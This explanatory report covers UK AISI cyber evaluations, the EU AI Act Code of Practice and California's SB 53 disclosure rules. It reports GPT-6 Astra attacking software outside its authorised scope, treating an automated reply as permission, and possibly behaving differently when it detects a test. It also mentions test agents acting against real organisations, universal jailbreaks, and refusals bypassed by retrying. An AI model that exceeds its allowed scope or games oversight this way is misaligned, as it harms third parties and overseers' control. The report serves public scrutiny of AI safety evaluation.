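AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving as it neared that limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score. But the simulation had the same gaps as the one in Kimi K3's test, such as having no defenders, and it also lacked the defensive software that many real networks have.

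AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network, and it later reached much the same conclusion about Kimi K3. So the risk to the hospital depends a lot on facts that no profile of Mythos Preview could contain, such as how quickly the hospital's staff install security updates.

Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the technology that controls industrial equipment, such as a hospital's ventilation or power supply. The model got stuck in the part of the simulation that involved ordinary IT, so AISI warned against treating the failure as reassurance about the security of such equipment.

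#### The May update

A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, a rise from three successes to six could easily be chance. The success on Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, makes a real improvement more likely. AISI pointed out that a model's abilities can change notably without a new release. A risk profile should therefore identify the exact version tested, since "Mythos Preview" describes at least two.

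AISI also estimated how fast models were improving at hacking. It used the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could, with 80% reliability, complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months.

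A horizon that doubles every 8 months is 2.8 times as long after a year, and one that doubles every 4.7 months is 5.9 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend or a single jump, partly because its tests had become too easy. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

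#### A better-defended network

AISI then spent five months building a harder simulation, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a route open. On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

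Twelve successes in 12 attempts are much stronger evidence than 3 in 10. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate runs from about 74% to 100%, but it applies only to the test conditions, which still favoured the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports AISI's caveats that the tested models had no working safeguards and that the network had automated protection but no security staff. AISI had also switched off some of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons. It said a mistake in its set-up had given the models more internal access than it intended, although they had no login details.

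Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But the centre also advised organisations to treat their analyses of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date, which a hospital, for example, can do without knowing how the models got in.

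### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026 AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short tasks, with five attempts per task, and on its simulated networks. For each model, it then looked for a closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two release dates.

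| Open-weight model | Test | Comparison with closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Similar to Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short tasks | Similar to Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Similar to Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's main finding is that both open-weight models perform like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The last row shows that this overstates V4 Pro's performance. On The Last Ones, it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and was not among the best at hacking even when it was released. The four-to-seven-month range fits GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two. In AISI's unpublished tests of open-weight models from 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

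A lag calculated this way measures past progress. GLM-5.2 matched models from before the big improvement that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April, and AISI added that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat that improvement. So the hospital shouldn't assume that a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear exactly seven months after the original.

AISI also warned that the lag applies only to hacking, because it had tested nothing else. This limit matters because estimates of the gap vary a lot between tests. In its Trends Report, AISI calculated a general gap of four months from one set of benchmarks and eight months from another, which measures how long a task models can complete. It suggested that the difference may arise because developers outside the lead train their models more heavily for popular benchmarks, or because open-weight models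 may struggle more with long tasks. Neither figure shows how far behind GLM-5.2 is at a specific task outside hacking, such as summarising patient notes.

The lag matters less in practice because of differences in price. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.6, an attacker could make 71 with V4 Pro. The extra attempts would be little use against a network V4 Pro can't break into, but they could help a great deal in searching many small organisations for the weakest. V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's short tasks, but retrying a few times got past the refusals.

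### GPT-6 Astra outside its limits

On 28 September 2026 AISI published findings on whether GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's flagship, stays within its instructions. AISI gave the model a simulated security test that covered only certain systems, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Astra carried out a complete attack on software outside those limits in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit.

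Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. So if a hospital's agents work overnight, an automatic message shouldn't be able to authorise anything that would normally need a person's consent.

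According to AISI, as quoted by Help Net Security, the main limitation was that Astra may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. The model might take risks that it would avoid on a real network, or it might behave better because the task looks like a test. AISI thought Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation, though OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to prevent it.

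OpenAI had given a more favourable account when it released the model on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra violates restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Both accounts could be correct, because a model can break fewer rules overall and still be more likely to commit one serious kind of violation. A buyer who read only OpenAI's account would not have learned about this exception.

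AISI tested Astra before its release but published these findings 25 days after it. Testing before release gives a developer time to fix problems but doesn't guarantee that the first customers will see the results.

### What anonymous results leave out

AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The report covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI does not label the models or companies in its results because, it says, it wanted to illustrate broad trends rather than compare particular models or developers.

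Anonymity probably has other advantages. A company risks less by sharing an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards off, if a poor result won't appear under its name. AISI can also report that some safeguards are weak without telling criminals which product to try. As a result, its reporting covers a wider range of subjects than a few named reports could, from biology to emotional dependence on chatbots.

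One AISI finding updates the early uplift studies of chatbots from 2023. AISI asked people without specialist training to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible version, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9, assumed to be 95%). As a hypothetical example, if 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have. Being able to write feasible instructions is far from being able to carry them out. AISI does not identify the models, so readers can't tell whether one that helped this much was available to download.

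The results on safeguards show most clearly what buyers lose when AISI doesn't name the systems it tests. AISI found a universal jailbreak, a prompt that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it tested. It also compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat the second's. A company planning to offer a chatbot to the public would want to know which system had the stronger safeguards.

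Buyers also can't infer how well a model resists attack from its general ability. AISI compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attack and found that ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The strength of the safeguards seemed to depend mainly on how much effort the developer had put into them. Because the models are anonymised, the public can't credit the developers who made that effort, and customers can't press careless developers to do more.

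It may be reasonable to withhold a closed model's name while the developer fixes a flaw. The case for withholding is much weaker for open-weight models, since developers can't fix downloaded copies and attackers can remove the refusals anyway. Naming a model with weak refusals would give a hospital using it a reason to add its own filters.

### Who decides what to publish

AISI says it withholds details of its high-risk tests, including its methods, to prevent misuse. AISI does not explain in the Trends Report, or in its posts on Mythos Preview and the open-weight lag, who approves its publications or whether developers may review drafts.

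A developer with a right to comment on a draft might spot a real mistake, such as a wrong setting that lowered the model's score. If the developer also had a right to object and could remove an embarrassing result, readers would have much less reason to trust the remaining results. AISI could make clear which right developers have by stating in each report whether the developer saw a draft and what changed as a result.

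Ministers could also influence AISI's reports, since AISI is part of the government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the Prime Minister received the Zero Energy findings before making a speech on human control of AI, the day before AISI published them. A government would want to know about such a result early, and there is no public sign that anyone altered it. But an outsider can't tell whether ministers are allowed to delay or stop a report.

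### Can a tester that needs permission be independent?

An institute that relies on companies' goodwill has a reason to avoid offending them. It might soften, delay or omit a finding, and the public would see only the final version. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists the lack of legal powers to access models among ten gaps in the UK's protections.

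AISI's closest public answer is its September letter, in which it described "daily conversation with industry partners" and long-standing arrangements to test their models. This addresses access but does little to answer the objection about independence, because critics worry about exactly this kind of close relationship.

AISI's record is a better defence. It published the Astra findings in the same month that the White House reportedly asked OpenAI to withhold models from the institute. It has also published an embarrassing account of one of its own cyber tests. *Incident Report* describes how AISI's security team detected unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 and found that AI agents in the test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. These cases show that AISI is willing to publish bad news, but readers can't tell from them how often it has withheld it.

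The committee wants to make access a legal requirement and create a separate regulator. The regulator could demand independent checks of a company's safety claims and delay or prohibit a model's release, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. AISI would supply technical evidence. An advantage of this division is that AISI could keep working closely with developers while the regulator handled enforcement.

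Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October the government proposed a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Such a legal power would be useful if a company simply refused to cooperate, but less so if the US government told an American company to refuse. Britain could then threaten to keep the model off its market, but a ban would also deprive British hospitals of it.

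This problem doesn't arise with open-weight models, because AISI can download them without permission. In July, AISI said it intended to run the same tests on Kimi K3 as on GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro once Moonshot published the weights. Three months after the weights came out, AISI's blog listed neither this follow-up nor an evaluation of GLM-5.3. Neither the developers nor the White House could have prevented those tests, so the more likely explanations are AISI's own priorities, its limited time, or a decision not to publish.

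## The EU's confidential model reports and public summaries

The European Union has the legal powers over AI developers that the British institute lacks. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess those they offer in Europe for large-scale dangers, even if the developers have no office there. Many leading developers have also agreed to give a detailed report on each such model to the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces this part of the Act. The public gets at most a summary, also written by the developer.

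### Which models pose systemic risk

The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. A model that would let criminals attack hundreds of hospitals at once could pose a systemic risk. A model's mistake about a dose in one patient's summary wouldn't count as one, even though it could be fatal.

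The main test is how much computing the developer used for training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model presumably qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the trained numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it would need 1.2 × 10^25, which is over it.

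*Article 52* of the Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue at the same time that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It needs this power because the amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to its danger. A company that distils a better model may get similar abilities with much less computing.

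The hospital is unlikely to take on these duties by adapting a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Training a model further on discharge letters would use far less than that.

### The Act's duties and the open-source exemption

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the four extra duties for these models. The developer must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the authorities, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Article 55 does not require the developer to publish the results.

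The European Commission's *Article 53* applies to general-purpose models of every size. Developers must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training.

Developers of open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties, but releasing a model's weights is not enough to qualify. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model, and the developer must also publish information about its architecture and use. The Commission adds that the developer must not monetise the model. The exemption could leave the hospital worse off in one respect, because its software supplier has a right to documentation from the developer of a closed model that the developer of an exempt open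 model need not write.

The Commission justifies the exemption by arguing that open-source models support research and are transparent by nature. That argument doesn't apply to systemic risk, because criminals can also use published weights and the developer can't recall them. The exemption therefore excludes systemic-risk models, and their developers have the same duties whether or not they publish the weights.

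### What goes into a Model Report

The Act's duties are broad, so the Commission asked independent experts to turn them into specific steps. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary and helps a company demonstrate compliance with the Act, though according to the chapter, following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

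A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each model, it then identifies the risks, estimates their probability and severity, and compares them with its own criteria, leaving a safety margin. It may go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. Every signatory must consider certain risks, including weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their framework for open-weight models, but an open-weight developer that follows the Code must assess it.

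The signatory reports the outcome to the AI Office in a Model Report. The report first describes the model, how the developer trained it, which versions exist and how the model should behave, including the developer's standing instructions to it. The developer must then explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Those conditions give the AI Office something to check later.

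The evidence must include all test results relevant to the systemic risks, with an explanation of how the developer ran and scored each test. The developer provides at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can see what the model did. The developer also compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities.

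The report must describe every safeguard and its limitations, the attackers the developer is trying to keep out, and the developer's plans for the model over the next six months. It also includes any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. A developer that used no outside evaluator has to justify that choice.

#### Deadlines and updates

The AI Office should have the report by the time the developer puts the model on the EU market. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late. In that case the developer must promptly send an interim version with its reasons for going ahead and any major changes to the wider risk landscape.

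The developer must update the report if something seriously undermines its justification, such as an incident or a new ability. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the update before releasing the change. An improvement as large as the one AISI found between two versions of Mythos Preview should lead to an update under the Code. The developer must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed or a better one will replace it within a month.

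The AI Office's copy must be complete, except for anything that national security laws require the developer to remove. For example, if an American developer learned its model's score on the classified hacking tests that President Trump ordered in June 2026, US law might prevent it from sharing the score with the AI Office.

### The public version

Signatories must publish a summary "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The developer first judges whether this condition is met. It could argue that publication is unnecessary because the AI Office already has the full report. Outside researchers could reply that they might find mistakes the AI Office missed, which would make publication necessary for a good assessment.

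A published summary must describe the assessment's results and the safeguards at a high level. The developer may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would make the safeguards less effective. The publication rule sets no deadline, and it doesn't require the developer to mark or explain what it removed, which California's law generally does require. A developer doesn't need to publish a summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that meets the Code's criteria.

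The table shows how the two versions might treat cyber misuse. The developer and all the details are invented. The right-hand column shows roughly the least the developer could publish.

| Subject | The AI Office's version | The public's version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Criminals with little training could break into small hospitals; moderate probability, high severity | The developer assessed cyber misuse and found the risk acceptable |
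| Test results | 9 of 20 simulated attacks succeeded without filters and 1 of 20 with them; methods and scoring attached | The model has strong hacking skills, which the safeguards greatly reduce |
| Samples | Five random transcripts from each test, some with working attacks | None |
| Safeguards | How the filters work, and a type of request that still gets past them | The developer filters requests and monitors accounts |
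| Protection of the weights | Which thieves the developer expects, and each measure against them | The developer protects the weights against theft |
| Reasons for going ahead | A full justification, and the conditions that would overturn it | Possibly nothing |

Removing details of the working attacks and the gap in the filters from the public summary is easy to defend. Removing the two test results is harder to defend, because an attacker would learn little from them and a buyer needs both. Without them, "greatly reduce" could describe a fall from nine successes to one or from nine to four. If the imaginary model were open-weight, the figure of nine would matter most, since criminals could run the model without the filters.

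Open-weight developers also have less to keep confidential. The Code requires them to protect a model's weights against theft only until they publish them, so the details of that protection no longer matter for that model after release. A closed model is also exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one downloadable model, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

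#### What signatories have published

The Code doesn't prescribe a title or format for the summaries, so it is hard to tell which documents companies intend as summaries. At the end of July 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI had outlined how its safety, security and transparency work fitted the Code. Such an outline may help a reader judge a company's general approach, but it can't replace the results for a particular model.

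A system card comes closer. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is an example, although it is unclear whether OpenAI regards it as a summary under the Code. The card goes beyond the minimum by including some of AISI's findings and having a public change log. Signatories must keep a similar log for the AI Office's copy of a Model Report.

OpenAI's public account of Astra shows how a high-level description can mislead. OpenAI reported fewer violations overall, and readers learned only later about the out-of-bounds attacks in AISI's simulation. If OpenAI already had AISI's result at release, a complete Model Report should have included it, but a summary could have left it out and still been accurate.

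### Who signed

The European Commission lists 21 companies as signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers the Model Reports. It had announced this the day before the list first appeared, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

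Meta refused to sign the Code, saying that it holds back innovation and that Europe has chosen the wrong approach to AI (Euronews, 2025). Nvidia is not on the list of signatories, and neither are DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, the three companies whose open-weight models CAISI assessed.

Companies had practical reasons to sign the EU code of practice. In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

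A company that doesn't sign the Code must still show the Commission, by other adequate means, that it complies with the Act. But the commitment to publish a summary comes from the Code, not Article 55. Z.ai may have to assess a systemic-risk model as thoroughly as OpenAI would, but it has not committed to publishing the results. A hospital is therefore least likely to get a summary for the Chinese open-weight models it might want to download.

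### What the Commission can publish

The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential business information. It is unclear whether it has published the list yet. Even a list of names alone would be useful, because outsiders can't tell which rules apply to GLM-5.2 without knowing how much computing power was used to train it.

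Articles 52, 53 and 55 don't require the Commission to publish Model Reports or its opinion of them. The confidentiality rules in Article 78 cover information that developers provide under Articles 53 and 55. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that these rules look balanced but in practice favour companies, which can often block access just by claiming that something is confidential.

This criticism applies less to what the AI Office sees, since signatories have promised it nearly complete reports, than to what it can tell others. But confidentiality would be a poor reason to withhold every finding about an open-weight model. The AI Office can download and test the model, and the scores need not reveal anything from the developer's private documents.

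So far the European Commission has mainly published general guidance. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how a company should divide responsibility for risk among its managers, staff and auditors. The AI Office also reported on a July meeting with signatories about marginal risk. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, developers may rely on marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and under strict evidence requirements. This should make it harder for developers to justify a dangerous model by citing an earlier one.

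Incident reports also go to the authorities. Under the Code, a developer that learns its model contributed to a death must normally report this to the AI Office within ten days, or within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The chapter's section on incidents doesn't require the developer to warn other customers, so a hospital could keep using a model while the AI Office investigates a death at another hospital.

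### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers have had to follow the rules since 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't fine them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the hospital may find less documentation for an older model than for a new one.

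The AI Office used its powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the Office's first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. In one, the Office asked developers about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance.

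Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. It links that number to safety and security measures, but Mondaq's account separates the safety and copyright requests more clearly, so the number probably refers to the copyright requests.

The Commission has not named the companies that received requests. A request doesn't mean that a company broke the law, so secrecy at this stage protects companies that may have done nothing wrong. But the hospital can't find out whether its model's developer had to answer questions about safety, or whether the answers satisfied the AI Office. No public decision about the safety of a named model appears to have followed by early December.

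Companies that build on a model and members of the public can send information to the AI Office. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission has opened a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for businesses that suspect their model's provider of a violation.

### How much the public should see

Critics think developers had too much influence on the rules. The ODI, a British institute that works on access to data, objects in *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* that the final round of drafting focused on model providers, which may have weakened the standard. It also worries that poor transparency could give people "a false sense of security". A summary that reported only acceptable risks and strong safeguards would have that effect on a hospital that couldn't check it.

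Developers argue that fuller reports would reveal their methods to competitors. In *Trade secrets in the AI era*, the lawyer Maienza explains that an AI company's advantage often lies in how it trains a system, not in the source code. This is a good reason to keep training methods out of a public summary, but a weak one for removing the number of simulated attacks that succeeded, since a rival could learn very little about those methods from it.

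The security argument also justifies withholding some details but not others. Transcripts of successful attacks could teach criminals, and a precise account of a filter's gaps could help them get past it. Secrecy is also part of some safeguards, such as limiting who can use a model while its dangers are still unclear. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* gives the example of Anthropic restricting Claude Mythos to vetted partners, partly to let defenders prepare. Anthropic and AISI could still tell the public that the model was unusually good at hacking.

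Much of the dispute is therefore about who decides what counts as a secret. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, treat trade secrecy as a conditional limit on transparency, with a public authority mediating between the two. They also warn that the Commission's template for training-data summaries could lead companies to disclose too little. Their approach would suit Model Reports well because the AI Office already holds nearly everything the developer left out of the public version. The Office could confirm that a summary is fair, or ask the developer to add a missing result, without publishing the rest.

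Independent testers could fill some of the gap without the AI Office. To help monitor a model after release, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. Signatories can't punish evaluators who follow certain rules for publishing their findings. They can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publishing the findings would materially increase the risk. Signatories choose the evaluators, but they must publish their selection criteria and can't rewrite the evaluators' results as a high-level description.

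## California's transparency reports and their redactions

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), has required large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments no later than the release of each new frontier model. They must normally explain any redactions. The EU's Code, by contrast, lets a developer decide that a public summary isn't necessary. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature notes that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

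### Which developers must report

California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes any further training by the developer. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens of text would exceed the EU's threshold but reach only 12% of California's. A model of that size would need about 167 trillion tokens to exceed California's.

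What a developer must publish also depends on its revenue in the previous year, including the revenue of its affiliates.

| Computing used in training | Annual revenue | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations or fewer | Any | Nothing |
| More than 10^26 | $500 million or less | A basic report with each new model |
| More than 10^26 | More than $500 million | A safety framework, and a report that also summarises its risk assessments |

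The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. The hospital might learn from this that the developer doesn't intend the model for medical work, but not how capable the model is at hacking.

Only large developers face fines under the law. The maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large. A hospital wouldn't become a frontier developer by adapting a model for its discharge letters, because the definition depends on how much computing a developer has used or intends to use itself.

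### Which risks count

The assessments concern "catastrophic risk", which the law defines narrowly. The model must be able to contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. It must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
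- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

Because of the second item, the definition may not cover attacks that a person directs, even if they do more than $1 billion of damage. For example, a criminal might use a model to write attacks on hospital software, but choose the targets and supervise each step. A developer could therefore leave out how much its model helps human hackers, which is a large part of what a hospital's security staff need to know.

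The law treats marginal risk more strictly. A developer may disregard the risk from information only if people can already find it in much the same form outside foundation models, such as in a textbook. It can't excuse a new model's weapons advice by showing that a rival's chatbot already gives the same advice. This helps prevent the gradual increase in risk that the *International AI Safety Report* warned about.

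### The framework and the report

A large developer's framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, how it uses outside evaluators, how it secures unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must follow the framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

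Each transparency report covers one model. In it, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and anything else it did to follow its framework. It can include this summary in a system card. A substantially modified version also needs a report, though each developer explains in its framework how it decides what counts as substantial.

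A California State Assembly committee pointed out in its analysis that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. One company could publish its model's success rate on every hacking test, while another reported only that its model stayed below the company's own threshold. Both might comply, but the hospital couldn't compare their models.

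Still, a good argument against writing specific tests into a statute is that models can improve faster than expected. The UK's AI Security Institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest simulated network, but two did. If California had chosen a hacking test in 2025, every leading model might soon have passed it. The legislature could have avoided this problem by letting an agency choose and update the tests.

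### The redaction rule

The rule on redactions is in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A developer may remove material from a document it publishes under that section only if this is necessary for one of these purposes:

- to protect its trade secrets
- to protect its own cybersecurity
- to protect public safety
- to protect the national security of the United States
- to comply with federal or state law.

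A developer that redacts a report must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must keep the redacted information for five years.

Suppose a developer's filters stop most hacking requests, but one way of phrasing a request still gets past them. The developer could black out the phrasing in its report and state that it removed details of a filter weakness to protect public safety. Attackers would learn little from that statement, but a hospital would learn that the filters have a known weakness and that the hospital may need its own protection.

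A developer can arguably avoid writing a note to justify a redaction by leaving the subject out of the report altogether, because then nothing has been blacked out. The law requires only summaries, which always omit something. For example, the developer could write that its filters greatly reduce the risk without giving the test results, as it could under the EU's Code.

The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer couldn't describe a fall from nine successful attacks to eight that way without risking a violation. But the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so it protects less well against vague summaries than against lies.

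Trade secrecy is the easiest ground for redaction to apply too broadly, since a company could claim that almost any test result would help its competitors. Martinez (2025), in a law review post, cites a law firm's view that California's disclosure rules bring open government into conflict with trade secret law. The word "necessary" should limit such claims, but the developer is the first to interpret it. The section doesn't require the developer to give the state the full version, though the five-year rule preserves the evidence in case an investigator later demands it.

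### Two OpenAI reports

The first prominent complaint under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI's framework requires models with high cybersecurity risk to have special safeguards against behaviour such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the model had reached the high-risk threshold and that OpenAI had apparently released it without those safeguards.

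OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report released with the model, where it explained when the extra safeguards were necessary. On this point, the report served SB 53's purpose by letting outsiders compare OpenAI's reasoning about one model with the company's general promises.

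However, a report on one model is an awkward place to clarify a framework. If OpenAI was materially changing the framework, it had to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it had no further duty if it was only explaining what the framework had always meant. Readers can't easily tell which it was doing when the original wording is ambiguous.

SB 53's good-faith exception might protect OpenAI's statements about its compliance, but it doesn't cover the separate duty to follow its framework. A court would therefore have to decide what the framework required. Because SB 53 mostly holds developers to rules they wrote themselves, they have a reason to promise less or to promise vaguely. Publishing the frameworks partly offsets this incentive, since customers and critics can see which company promises least.

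OpenAI's later system card for GPT-6 Astra includes some of the UK institute's findings, which SB 53 does not require. The law requires only a summary of how far outside evaluators were involved, so a developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so.

But SB 53 doesn't guarantee that a report will include a finding like the institute's later one about Astra's out-of-bounds attacks. It requires the results of assessments conducted under the developer's own framework. If the institute's test wasn't one of those, OpenAI had no clear duty to include the result. OpenAI also doesn't have to issue a new report when someone else discovers a problem.

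### What only the state sees

The transparency report is due when a developer makes a model available to others. A company can use a model internally for months before that, as OpenAI was doing with the experimental models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. For internal use, SB 53 has developers report confidentially to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

Large developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and tell the office about. All frontier developers, large or not, must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

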